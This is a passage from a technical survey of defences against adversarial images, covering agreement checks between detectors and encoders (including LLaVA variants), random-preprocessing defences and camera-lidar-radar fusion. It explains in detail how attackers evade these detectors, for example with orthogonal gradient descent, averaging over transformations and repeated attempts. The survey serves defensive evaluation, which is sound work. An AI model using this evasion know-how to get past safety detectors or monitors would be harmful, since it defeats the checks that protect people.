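where N_det and N_seg are the numbers of objects each model reports. If the detector reports ten objects, the segmenter eight, and seven match, C is 14/18, or 0.78. The system raises an alarm when C falls below a threshold.

They paired each of six detectors with each of five segmenters, for 30 pairs. They then attacked each model separately on 1,000 driving scenes, using 40 steps of projected gradient descent with a budget of 16/255. Every pair detected attacks on either member with an AUC above 85%. Most exceeded 95%, and the best reached 99.9%.

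Surprisingly, the best pairs were the most similar. One combined the detector Faster R-CNN with the segmenter Mask R-CNN. The two models have closely related designs and, in this pair, used the same type of backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the image). Attacks transferred well between them. An attack on the detector cut its accuracy score from 30.2 to 0.18 and the segmenter's from 19.8 to 1.5. A check on a single label would often have failed for this pair.

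Chen and colleagues explain that the attack made both models report objects that weren't there, but the numbers, sizes and labels of these objects differed. Faster R-CNN reported many more false riders and motorcycles than Mask R-CNN did, so few of the false objects matched. Similar models also agreed more closely on clean images than less similar models did, which made the drop in agreement under attack easier to see. When the models were less similar, attacks on one often left the other fairly accurate, so some of their objects still matched.

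This doesn't show that similarity itself helps. Some of the dissimilar pairs included Mask2Former, a segmenter that reported a very large number of objects even on clean images, so any pair containing it would have trouble telling clean images from attacked ones. The attacks were also untargeted, meaning they tried to make the output as wrong as possible without pushing the two models towards the same mistake. A shared backbone probably makes it easier for an attacker to get both models to overlook the same pedestrian, because the models' gradients are likely to point in similar directions.

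### Attacking both models at once

Chen and colleagues also tried two attacks on both models together. The joint attack raises the sum of the two models' losses. The consistent joint attack adds a term that rewards similar outputs:

L = β · L_con + (1 − β) · (L_det + L_seg)

L_con is the cosine similarity between the two models' candidate objects before each model discards its duplicates, and β sets the weight on consistency. The table shows the average results.

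| Images | Detector accuracy | Segmenter accuracy | Consistency score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Attack on detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Attack on segmenter only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Joint attack | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Consistent joint attack | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The consistent joint attack closed about half of the gap between the single-model attacks and clean images, and it still ruined both outputs. The check still kept the AUC of 0.95 mentioned earlier, with β at 0.995. This is evidence that making two complex outputs agree is harder than making both wrong. Two outputs can differ in many more ways when they describe a street scene with a dozen objects than when each is a single label.

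It is weak evidence about a determined attacker, though. The accuracy figures in the table match those of RetinaNet with a transformer backbone and Mask R-CNN, a detector and a segmenter with different types of backbone. The paper reports no such scores for the similar pairs it recommends, where a consistent joint attack would presumably be easiest.

The attack also optimised a stand-in for the check. The alarm depends on matches between the models' final lists of objects, but L_con compares the long lists of candidates from which those objects are selected. Two models could have similar candidates and still output different objects. Chen and colleagues say the loss could be improved.

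A single weighted sum is a poor way to make an image fool the classifier and also pass the detector, because no one weight may work throughout the search. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call the main problem perturbation waste. The search may use up its budget improving the image's score on a detector that already accepts it, while the classifier is still right, or the reverse. Their first remedy is to work at each step only on a condition that the image doesn't yet meet. The second also removes the part of each step that lies along the other condition's gradient, so that progress on one condition doesn't undo progress on the other.

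These methods broke four published detectors. One detector compared the outputs of two classifiers, the second of which saw a transformed version of the image. Its designers had reported an AUC of 0.95 against the most successful attack they tried. At a false positive rate of 5%, Bryniarski and colleagues produced their chosen wrong label without being detected 93% of the time with a perturbation budget of 0.01, and every time with a budget of about 8/255. An AUC of 0.95 against an attack that uses one weighted loss is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust.

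### The attacker's goal and budget

An attack that corrupts the output for every object in a scene is easy to notice. A real attacker is more likely to want one specific error, which the consistency score might not reveal. Suppose both models correctly report 20 objects, and an attack then makes the detector miss one pedestrian. The models still agree on 19 objects, so C is 38/39, or 0.97. That is higher than the average for clean images, even though the attack fooled only one model.

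The same error lowers C more when the scene has fewer objects. C is 0.8 when the detector misses one of three objects and 0 when it misses the only one. Chen and colleagues tested their system on a real car with a printed stop sign that the detector missed at 25 and 20 metres. The segmenter still detected the sign, and the system logged an alarm. It is less clear whether the system would do so on a busy street. Checking each object separately would catch more of these errors, but it would also create many more chances for a false alarm on clean images.

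An earlier system of this type shows a problem with how the tests treat the perturbation budget. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses one network to label every pixel of a street scene and estimate its depth. The detector finds edges in the image, the labels and the depth map, since the outline of a car should appear in all three. It then compares the edges in pairs and raises an alarm if at least two of the three pairs are too dissimilar.

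At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught 31% of attacked images from one set of driving scenes at a budget of 4/255, 71% at 8/255 and 96% at 16/255. On another set it caught 85% at 4/255 and nearly all at the larger budgets. Klingner and colleagues conclude that the detector reliably catches large changes, so other defences need to handle only small ones.

But an attacker who may change each colour value by 16 can also change it by only 4. They note that attacks at a budget of 4/255 or less could fool the network to a large degree without setting off the detector. If an attacker can evade the detector 69% of the time with a small change, a larger budget can't lower that figure. When detection improves with the budget, the attack is using the larger changes to do more damage rather than to evade the detector. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern, including for their joint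 attack, and took it as the desired behaviour.

Klingner and colleagues also tried attacks that aimed for consistent edges. At 8/255, the detector caught 74% of images from a plain joint attack and 76% or 77% from versions that tried to evade it. They attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's two goals, and conclude that even white-box knowledge doesn't help the attacker. But Tramèr and colleagues' rule is that an attack that gains nothing from knowing about the defence is probably a bad attack. The orthogonal attack evaded the detector somewhat better, and 62% of its images were caught. The two goals may still conflict, because the outputs have to match edges in the photograph itself, and a small change can hardly move those edges.

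### Several encoders inside one model

Checks between large encoders have had even less testing, but one set of experiments measures how attacks transfer between encoders and what happens when a single model uses two. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, with different encoders. They used ordinary CLIP; FARE, a version of CLIP hardened by adversarial training; and AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, large encoders that went through much more adversarial training.

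They attacked each version and gave the altered images to the others. The table shows caption quality at a budget of 8/255, where higher scores mean a closer match to human-written captions.

| Attack made on | CLIP | FARE | AdvXL-H | AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126.5 | 117.9 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
| FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
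| AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | 46.6 |

Attacks on CLIP destroyed its captions and barely affected the other versions. That could be because the other encoders are hardened. But CLIP, which is very easy to fool directly, lost only about a tenth of its score to attacks made on the AdvXL encoders, so these encoders seem to have different weaknesses. All the versions used the same language model, which evidently did little to help attacks transfer. A check that compared captions from CLIP and AdvXL-G would probably catch most of these attacks, although Malik and colleagues did not test one.

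Instead, they trained LLaVA to use two encoders at once, and attacked the combined model. Caption scores fell as follows.

| Encoders | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 20.6 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| FARE | 117.9 | 69.6 | 61.1 | 46.7 |
| AdvXL-H | 108.4 | 103.1 | 93.8 | 72.7 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 102.4 | 93.2 | 75.6 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.9 | 26.3 | 18.1 | 10.9 |
| AdvXL-G and FARE | 116.8 | 72.4 | 64.8 | 49.3 |
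| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.9 | 102.2 | 94.4 | 77.1 |

At 4/255, adding CLIP to AdvXL-G cut the score from 93.2 to 18.1, close to the 12.4 of CLIP alone. Malik and colleagues conclude that the weakest encoder limits the robustness of the whole model. This limit is approximate, since at 8/255 the two AdvXL encoders together did slightly better than either alone, while on one set of questions about images, AdvXL-G with CLIP scored 30.2% and CLIP alone scored 33.8%. The pattern also held when they ran a stronger attack on the two fully hardened pairs. At 8/255, AdvXL-G and FARE together scored 19.7, compared with 47.1 for AdvXL-G alone and 18.0 for FARE alone.

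### Why comparing outputs is different

Despite these results, a disagreement detector could still be stronger than its weakest encoder. In the combined model, the language model receives both encoders' vectors and produces one answer. It learned to rely on CLIP, whose vectors are more informative on clean images, and was not trained to ignore them when they conflict with those of AdvXL-G. An attacker can therefore use the whole budget on CLIP. If the system instead compared separate answers from the two encoders, that attack would produce a disagreement, and the attacker would have to fool AdvXL-G as well to avoid detection.

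In the toy case, suppose that fooling CLIP takes a change of length 1, fooling the hardened encoder takes a change of length 4, and their gradients are unrelated. A change of about 1 may then be enough to fool the combined model, while evading the check takes √(1² + 4²), or about 4.12. Evading a check that requires agreement always takes at least as large a change as fooling its strongest member.

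By the same figures, the weak encoder adds little, since fooling the hardened encoder alone would already take 4. The check would mainly help by letting CLIP supply the more accurate answers while AdvXL-G guarded against attacks. But that works only if the two encoders agree on clean images, and they often don't. On questions about text in pictures, the version with CLIP was right 44.1% of the time and the version with AdvXL-G 24.3%. CLIP must therefore have been right and AdvXL-G wrong on at least about a fifth of the questions, and the check would raise a false alarm on each.

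Using only ordinary encoders would avoid much of that disagreement but offer less protection. A perturbation budget of 2/255 cut the CLIP version's score from 126.5 to 20.6. Under the toy formula, fooling five equally fragile encoders at once would take a perturbation of about 3.2/255 if their gradients had a cosine of 0.25, or 4.5/255 if their gradients were unrelated. Raising the required perturbation above the usual test budget of 8/255 would take more than 16 encoders with unrelated gradients. This is only a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that diversity would have to be combined with hardening to stop a white-box attacker.

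### What a convincing test would contain

A convincing test would give the attacker a specific goal, such as making every encoder report the same wrong object or miss the same pedestrian. The testers would set the alarm threshold for a very low false positive rate on ordinary images, including noisy ones. The two driving systems above each process about 20 frames a second. At the 5% false positive rate that Klingner and colleagues used, a car would get a false alarm every second on average, and at 1% it would get one every five seconds.

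The attack should target the score that triggers the alarm, or a close approximation that the testers have checked against it. Bryniarski and colleagues offer two methods that are a good start, though they warn against applying them blindly, since another defence may need a different attack. Some recent work on CLIP-type encoders includes part of such a test. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a detector trained on images from one attack and tested on four others. It also reports a test in which the attacker takes the detector into account, and only this test bears on a joint attack.

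An attacker's knowledge of a check matters even when the check doesn't use the model it protects. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) describes a detector that compares an image's CLIP vector with those of a few specially chosen captions. It doesn't need access to the classifier under attack, so it is easy to add to an existing system. But anyone can download CLIP, so an informed attacker can compute the same similarities and account for them when searching for an adversarial image.

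Two checks would show whether the attack was strong enough. Its success rate should never fall as larger changes to the image are allowed, and it should be close to 100% when there is no limit. With no limit, the attacker can replace the whole image with a clean photograph of something else, which the encoders will correctly identify and so agree on.

The testers should also add encoders one at a time and measure how large a change is needed to fool all of them. If the required change stops growing after two or three encoders, the encoders probably share weaknesses, as in the toy case with a positive cosine. The testers should also compare the set with a single hardened encoder that uses the same total compute. If fooling that encoder takes as large a change as fooling the set, the defender would do better to run it alone, which avoids the false alarms caused by disagreement between encoders.

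## Does random preprocessing stop an attacker who knows about it?

Running several large encoders takes a lot of compute. A defender can get several predictions with less compute by running one model on copies of the input that are randomly resized, cropped, compressed or made noisier. The attacker can't predict the random settings, and an adversarial change that depends on exact pixel values may stop working when those values shift.

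Defenders use the copies in two ways. One is voting, in which the system averages the model's predictions over n copies and reports the label with the highest average:

g(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ f(r(x; θᵢ))

Here r is the random alteration, θᵢ is its settings for copy i (such as the angle of a rotation), and f gives the probabilities the model assigns to the labels. The system can also use flagging, which raises an alarm if too few of the copies get the same label. Flagging is a disagreement detector in which every module has the same weights.

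Flagging is harder for an attacker to beat than voting. If 60% of the copies of an attacked image get the same wrong label, the attacker wins the vote, but a system that requires 90% agreement raises an alarm. Flagging also inconveniences honest users, because a clean image triggers an alarm whenever the alterations cause enough of its copies to be mislabeled. Most of the tests below measure only the final label, so they are indirect evidence about flagging.

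### Averaging over random draws

Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, tested networks that label every pixel of a photograph. Altering the attacked image made the networks markedly more robust, but the improvements were "rather marginal" when the attacker had accounted for the alteration.

The standard way to take random alterations into account is expectation over transformation. At every step, the attacker draws m random settings, computes the gradient for each, and follows the average:

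xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign( (1/m) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(f(r(xₜ; θⱼ)), y) ) ]

This is ordinary projected gradient descent, except that it averages the gradient over m random draws of the preprocessing. Each draw's gradient has one part that raises the loss for almost any draw and another that is specific to that draw. Averaging keeps the shared part and shrinks the rest by a factor of about √m, so 100 draws shrink it about tenfold.

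The attacker doesn't have to guess the defender's settings, because both sides draw from the same distribution. The attacker can also test an image offline. If it fools the model on all of 100 fresh draws, the attacker can be 95% confident that it works on at least 97% of draws.

Some alterations have no useful gradient. When a system rounds colour values, a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. To get around this, the attacker runs the real rounding step forwards but computes the gradient as if the step were a smooth function with similar outputs. For rounding, the simplest substitute is a function that returns its input unchanged, since a rounded value is always close to the original. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced this method in 2018.

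The randomly altered copies act like an ensemble with unlimited members. They all come from the same image and go through the same weights, so their gradients probably point in similar directions. In the earlier toy case, a cosine of just 0.25 between members' gradients meant that even unlimited members could only double the change the attacker needed.

### The barrage of random transforms

A 2019 defence called the barrage of random transforms (BaRT) used far more randomness than its predecessors. It applies a large set of image transformations in random order, each with random settings. Its designers reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences. Many of the transformations have no useful gradient, so to attack BaRT in their tests, the designers trained small neural networks to imitate the transformations and used the imitations' gradients.

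In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) found that these imitations had made the attack weak. BaRT's designers could not release their code or weights, so Sitawarin and colleagues built their own version and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an attack budget of 16/255. Their version labelled 88.1% of clean images correctly, and 52.3% under an attack that relied mainly on imitation networks. Accuracy fell to 36.5% when the attack treated every transformation as if it left the image unchanged, and to 25.2% when it used exact gradients wherever they existed.

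One reason is that each pixel in an imitating network's output could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away. Such a network can't imitate a crop, which may move pixels much further across a 224-pixel image. The attack also had to pass gradients through several of these networks in a row, and one bad imitation could spoil the result.

BaRT might have failed because of its particular settings, so Sitawarin and colleagues designed the strongest random defence they could. They started with 33 transformations that all had usable gradients and used an automated search to choose how often and how strongly to apply each one. They then attacked the defence in several ways.

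| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (8/255) | Accuracy on Imagenette (16/255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with averaged gradients | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Plain expectation over transformation | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Sitawarin and colleagues' attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

On Imagenette, plain averaging made the defence look more than ten times as robust as it was. The new attack worked better mainly because it was less affected by random variation in the gradients. Plain averaging computes a loss for each copy and then averages the losses. The new attack first averages the model's raw scores for each label, then raises the score of the highest-scoring wrong label relative to that of the right one. It also puts more weight on the parts of the gradient that tend to transfer between models, and uses momentum, which carries part of the previous steps into each new one. Accuracy fell only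 to 23% with momentum but not the new loss, and only to 51% without momentum.

AutoAttack did worst because it usually stops attacking an image as soon as the model misclassifies it once. Against a random defence, that one error may be luck, and the same image may not fool the model on the next random draw.

The defence did better on CIFAR-10. An undefended model scored 0% under attack, so random transformations provided some protection. But ordinary adversarial training reached 46.9%, and combining it with random transformations gave only 41.3%. On Imagenette, adversarial training scored up to 37.1%, while the combination scored 8.7%. Sitawarin and colleagues explain that adversarial training needs strong attacks to train on. Their attack took more than 1,000 steps to reach full strength, but they could run only 50 steps per training image.

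### Why training for random changes removes the protection

Many randomised defences can be broken without averaging gradients. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues attacked five defences that earlier researchers had broken with averaged gradients, this time using only one random draw per step. The attacks succeeded between 96.1% and 100% of the time. Against a defence that randomly resizes and pads the image, the attack succeeded with 200 gradients per image, compared with 30,000 in the original attack.

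Plain attacks work because every step uses a new random draw, so taking many small steps averages over the randomness anyway. Gao and colleagues also tested a defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. With a budget of 8/255 and 50 gradients per image, attacks with and without averaging both produced a chosen wrong label 99% of the time. Averaging did help against a defence with heavier randomness, which added strong noise to each image. A targeted attack that computed 1,000 gradients succeeded 40.3% of the time with averaging and 34.8% without.

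A defender could add more randomness, but heavy alterations also confuse the model on clean images. Designers usually fix this by training the model on altered images until the alterations no longer change its answers. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection, because if a model's answer never depends on the random settings, attacking the defended model is the same as attacking the original one.

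They proved a version of this for a simple case. Each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The undefended classifier reports the sign of the number. The defence adds a random number that averages 1, so it shifts the inputs as well as blurring them. Retraining moves the classifier's boundary to cancel the shift, and voting over many copies then cancels the blur. For a budget of 0.5 and random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, their formulas give these results:

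| Classifier | Right on clean inputs | Share of those still right under attack | Right under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random preprocessing, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random preprocessing, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, with voting over many copies | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, where random preprocessing appears to help until retraining and voting remove the benefit. The last column shows that, in this example, the defence never increases the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack. It only makes the classifier wrong on more clean inputs, and the ones it still gets right are further from the boundary on average.

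Gao and colleagues found similar results on real images. They applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to Imagenette photographs and attacked the model before and after training it on transformed images. Training raised accuracy on clean images above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. The same happened to a lesser degree when the defence added random noise. Defenders can also use noise to prove limits on what an attack can do, and the argument does not undermine those proofs.

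The trade-off also affects flagging. To keep false alarms rare, the model must give the same label to nearly every copy of a clean image, and training it to do so may make its labels equally consistent on attacked images. For future defences, Gao and colleagues suggest looking for randomness that changes the model's output only on adversarial inputs, which is what a flagging detector needs. They also suggest dividing a task into independent parts, for example by modality, so the attacker has to fool all of them.

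### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that combines random alterations with a new way of counting votes. The defence was inspired by human eyes, whose constant small movements provide many slightly different views of an object. It copies each CIFAR image at four resolutions, from 32 pixels across down to 4, then scales the copies back to full size and adds noise, small shifts, and slight changes in contrast and colour. A single network then processes the whole stack of copies at once.

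Fort and Lakshminarayanan also noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, many of its intermediate layers still respond as they would to a dog. They therefore trained a small classifier on each of several layers and combined the predictions using a rule called CrossMax. The rule first subtracts each layer's highest score from all that layer's scores, so that one layer's extremely high scores can't decide the result. It then subtracts each label's highest score across the layers from all of that label's scores. Finally, for each label, it keeps a score below the top one, such as the third highest.

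Suppose four layers each give "dog" 2 points and "car" 0, and an attack has made a fifth give "dog" 0 and "car" 20. A plain average gives "dog" 1.6 points and "car" 4, so the attack succeeds. Under CrossMax, the scores for "dog" become 0, 0, 0, 0 and −20, and those for "car" become −2, −2, −2, −2 and 0. The third-highest score is 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", so "dog" wins.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. They were also confident because, when they attacked the network, the changes often looked to a person like the target label. They hypothesised that models with this property are robust.

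Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues re-evaluated the defence, separating the effects of its random alterations from those of its voting rule. They trained it with its public code, which gave a starting figure of 62% on CIFAR-10. They then plotted how the loss changed as they moved an image in two directions. The surface was full of sharp spikes, where an attack that follows gradients easily gets stuck. It became much smoother when they fixed the random settings. Averaging over many draws also smoothed it, though small spikes remained. They then strengthened the attack in stages, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

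| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Images computed with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients also averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax did the most damage of any single stage on CIFAR-10. CrossMax makes each label's score depend largely on one layer at a time, and which layer that is can change as soon as the attacker raises the score. Fort and Lakshminarayanan considered this an advantage, but it also gives the attack poor gradients. Averaging over random draws had a smaller effect at first, though the final stage used up to 100 draws per step. The figures come from 100 test images, so small differences between stages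 mean little, but the overall fall is far too large to be chance.

The attacked images sometimes resembled the target label, even though the defence was weak. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that this resemblance is common when robust models are attacked, but that it can also occur with models that aren't robust.

The error in their first version came from running several attacks one after another and measuring each attack's budget from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image. After ten attacks, a colour value could have moved by 80 steps out of 255 instead of 8.

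Fort and Lakshminarayanan also used CrossMax to combine ten separate networks. At a budget of 6/255, this ensemble's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17 times that of an ordinary average of the same networks. This is weak evidence that the separate networks protect one another, because the test used two of AutoAttack's standard attacks and computed their gradients through CrossMax, which the re-evaluation showed can hide gradients in a single network.

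### Adding noise to a vision-language model's input

Malik and colleagues tested a much simpler defence, adding random noise to the image, on LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder. At a budget of 8/255, their strongest attack cut LLaVA's caption score from 121.3 to 1.6 and its accuracy on questions about images to zero. Adding noise restored much of the performance on attacked images and had little effect on clean ones. They describe the restored performance as comparable with that of hardened models, but the comparison is loose because the hardened models' caption scores ranged from 11 to 57 under the same attack.

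They describe this as a black-box setting, but the attacker has the model's weights and gradients. The attacker doesn't know about the noise, so the attack isn't adapted to the defence. They also tried an attacker who knew about the noise and averaged over it, and the noise still helped substantially. However, they caution that the protection does not extend to fully adaptive white-box attackers. Sitawarin and colleagues' results support that caution, since their random defence kept 70.8% accuracy against an attack that used plain averaging but only 6.3% against a better attack.

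Noise apparently works because the attack, unlike a clean photograph, relies on a precise arrangement of pixels. With CLIP, adding noise changed the encoder's representations of attacked images much more than those of clean images. It also moved the attacked representations back towards the clean ones, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71.

A flagging detector could use this difference by measuring how far an image's representation moves when the system adds noise. That would give the defender some of the selective randomness that Gao and colleagues recommend. But Malik and colleagues did not test such a detector, so its false positive rate and its performance against an adaptive attacker are unknown. An attacker who averages over noisy copies searches for images that the model gets wrong on most copies, and the representations of such images may move less under noise.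 A targeted attack could also push every copy towards the same wrong caption.

The signal also disappeared in their most robust model, where noise moved clean and attacked representations by similar amounts. Adversarial training had already brought these representations close together, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. A defender who hardens the encoder may therefore benefit less from flagging attacks, although the hardened model makes fewer mistakes under attack. Using more noise also makes captions of clean photographs worse. In a separate test, going from the mildest to the most severe Gaussian noise lowered the CLIP version's caption score on these photographs by 34%.

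Diffusion-based purification adds noise to the image to drown out the attacker's change, then uses an image generator to remove the noise. Gao and colleagues class the best-known system, DiffPure, as another form of random preprocessing, and warned in 2022 that it is hard to evaluate because it is complex and needs a lot of computation. Removing the noise takes many steps, and the attacker has to compute gradients through all of them, for many random draws. A weak attack could therefore make purification look robust, as happened with BaRT.

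### Attackers who try again

Random preprocessing can help when attackers know little and get few attempts. Gao and colleagues note that it adds noise to the answers a black-box attacker receives, which makes it harder to find an image that reliably fools the system. The attacker may still work out which alterations the system uses and average over them on a substitute model, unless the defender keeps changing the alterations.

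But randomness also gives attackers a reason to send the same image again. A deterministic system that rejects an image once will always reject it. If a random system lets the image through 10% of the time, an attacker who sends it 22 times has a 90% chance of getting it through at least once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes that randomness can directly make a system more vulnerable to such attackers, and that defences are often just as robust without it. It recommends avoiding randomness wherever possible, partly because deterministic defences are easier to test.

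The measured accuracy of Sitawarin and colleagues' random defence depended heavily on how they counted errors. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy averaged 85.5% over repeated runs, but fell to 77.3% when they counted an image as an error if the model misclassified it even once during the attack.

Flagging makes repeated attempts riskier, because each failure may raise an alarm. An operator could also compute the random settings from the image and a secret key, so that an identical image always gets the same result. The attacker could get around this by changing a single pixel before each attempt, which would produce new settings but hardly affect the attack. To stop that, the operator would have to recognise near-identical images, as Blacklight is designed to do.

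## Can one attack fool several sensors or modalities consistently?

Separate sensors provide stronger diversity than separate encoders because they don't share one input that an attacker can alter. A camera records light and colour, a laser scanner (lidar) measures the distance to many points by timing the reflections of its own pulses, and a radar measures distance and speed using radio waves. To fool them all, an attacker has to change the object itself or send false signals to several sensors at once, and the resulting errors have to agree.

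Most known attacks reach only one sensor. A sticker changes the colours of a road sign but hardly affects its shape, so the laser scanner still measures nearly the same points. Firing a laser at the scanner can create false points, but the camera image may stay normal. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that combining the two attacks would cost more, be easier to spot and require precise timing.

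### Merging signals and comparing them

Driving systems usually combine their sensors by fusion, which merges the signals into one estimate of what is on the road. Some merge raw data or the features that separate networks extract, and others merge the networks' final results. A consistency check, which is a disagreement detector for sensors, keeps the results separate and compares them. The checks described earlier compare two tasks run on one camera image, so they compare modules but not sensors.

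*Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) describes fusion's core assumption as that at least one sensor will usually provide reliable information. But a fused system can have a reliable sensor and still be wrong. Suppose three sensors each score the evidence for a pedestrian, with positive scores meaning "yes", and the system adds the scores. If two sensors each give 2 and an attack makes the third give −10, the total is −6 and the car drives on. A consistency check on the same scores would raise an alarm.

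Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) found in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* that real fusion models fail in a similar way. One of their models detected cars from a camera image, a depth map from a laser scanner and a depth map computed from a pair of cameras. Its average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the model misses cars or reports false ones, was 93.5 on clean inputs. It dropped to 14.3 when they attacked the camera image alone, and below 4 when they attacked either depth map alone. Averaging the outputs of three separate networks did no better.

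An extra sensor can give the attacker an easier target. According to *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021), adding camera images to a laser-based detector made it more vulnerable, because successful attacks mostly exploited the image features. In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked fusion models through the camera alone, even though designers consider it the less important sensor in camera-laser fusion.

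### How camera-radar systems depend on the camera

In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two systems that detect objects and three that estimate depth. They manipulated one sensor's data at a time, without using the models' weights or gradients. The eight camera manipulations were three kinds of ordinary blur, four kinds of motion blur and the distortion from an extra lens. An attacker can cause the motion blur by disturbing the camera's stabiliser with sound. The three radar manipulations added errors to the measured distances, inserted ghost points and removed real points.

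The camera manipulations did much more damage than the radar manipulations. The strongest vertical motion blur lowered both object detectors' scores by 25% and raised the depth estimators' average errors by 116% to 412%. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered the detection scores by less than 3% and raised the depth errors by 2% to 4%. Even radar distance errors of 200% raised the depth errors by at most 21%.

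Zhou and colleagues explain that camera-radar systems rely on the camera's dense images and treat the sparse radar points as supplementary. These detectors commonly use the camera to propose objects, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This removes many false radar points, but if the camera misses a pedestrian, the system may also discard the radar points that would have revealed the mistake. A useful consistency check would therefore need the unfiltered radar data.

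They propose such a check. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it computes

e = |d_camera − d_radar| / (σ_camera + σ_radar)

where each d is a sensor's estimate of the distance to the same point and each σ is the uncertainty of that estimate. If the camera puts a car at 40 metres, with an uncertainty of 4, and the radar puts it at 20 metres, with an uncertainty of 1, then e is 20/5, or 4. Zhou and colleagues did not test the check. They also point out that a large e doesn't reveal which sensor is wrong, and suggest comparing each sensor with a prediction based on the previous few moments.

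### Finding the odd one out

Yang and colleagues trained a network to name the inconsistent modality. For k modalities, their odd-one-out network takes the features extracted from each and outputs k + 1 probabilities, one for each modality being the attacked one and one for no attack. The system then computes

z = Σᵢ oᵢ · eᵢ

where oᵢ is the probability that modality i is the odd one out, and eᵢ merges the features of all the modalities except i. The last term, for no attack, merges them all. If the network is 95% sure that an attacker has altered the camera image, the result comes almost entirely from the other two inputs. In training, Yang and colleagues attacked each modality in turn and taught the network to name it. The table gives the average precision for cars.

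| How the model combines its inputs | Clean | Camera attacked | Laser depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the features | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Averaging the outputs | 93.6 | 12.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Odd-one-out network | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Leaving out the attacked input, if known | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

The attacks were white-box and adaptive because they used the gradients of the whole defended system. However, they ran for only ten steps, and earlier tests with ten-step attacks had made Pang and colleagues' ensemble look much stronger than it was.

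The network was also an accurate detector on this driving data, recognising 96.2% of clean inputs as clean and naming the attacked modality at least 93.5% of the time. On kitchen videos, where the three modalities were images, motion and sound, it recognised only 66.8% of clean inputs, so it would have raised a false alarm on about a third of them. Yang and colleagues explain that the driving inputs largely repeat the same information, while the kitchen inputs have less in common. Choosing sensors therefore involves a trade-off, because sensors that measure very different things are harder to deceive together but also harder to compare.

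Yang and colleagues also found that their network identified attacks on the kitchen videos' motion data 88.6% of the time when it compared the modalities' features, but only 41.3% of the time when it compared their final outputs. Most disagreement detectors compare final outputs, so they may be discarding useful evidence.

The method assumes that there are at least three modalities and that the attacker alters only one. If an attacker made two of them produce the same error, the network could misidentify the unaltered one as the one attacked. The second assumption may not hold for the driving data, because two of the three inputs come from cameras. A digital attack can change the camera image without changing the stereo depth map, but painting the road would change what both cameras record. Yang and colleagues leave physical attacks and attacks on several modalities to future work.

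### An object that two sensors miss

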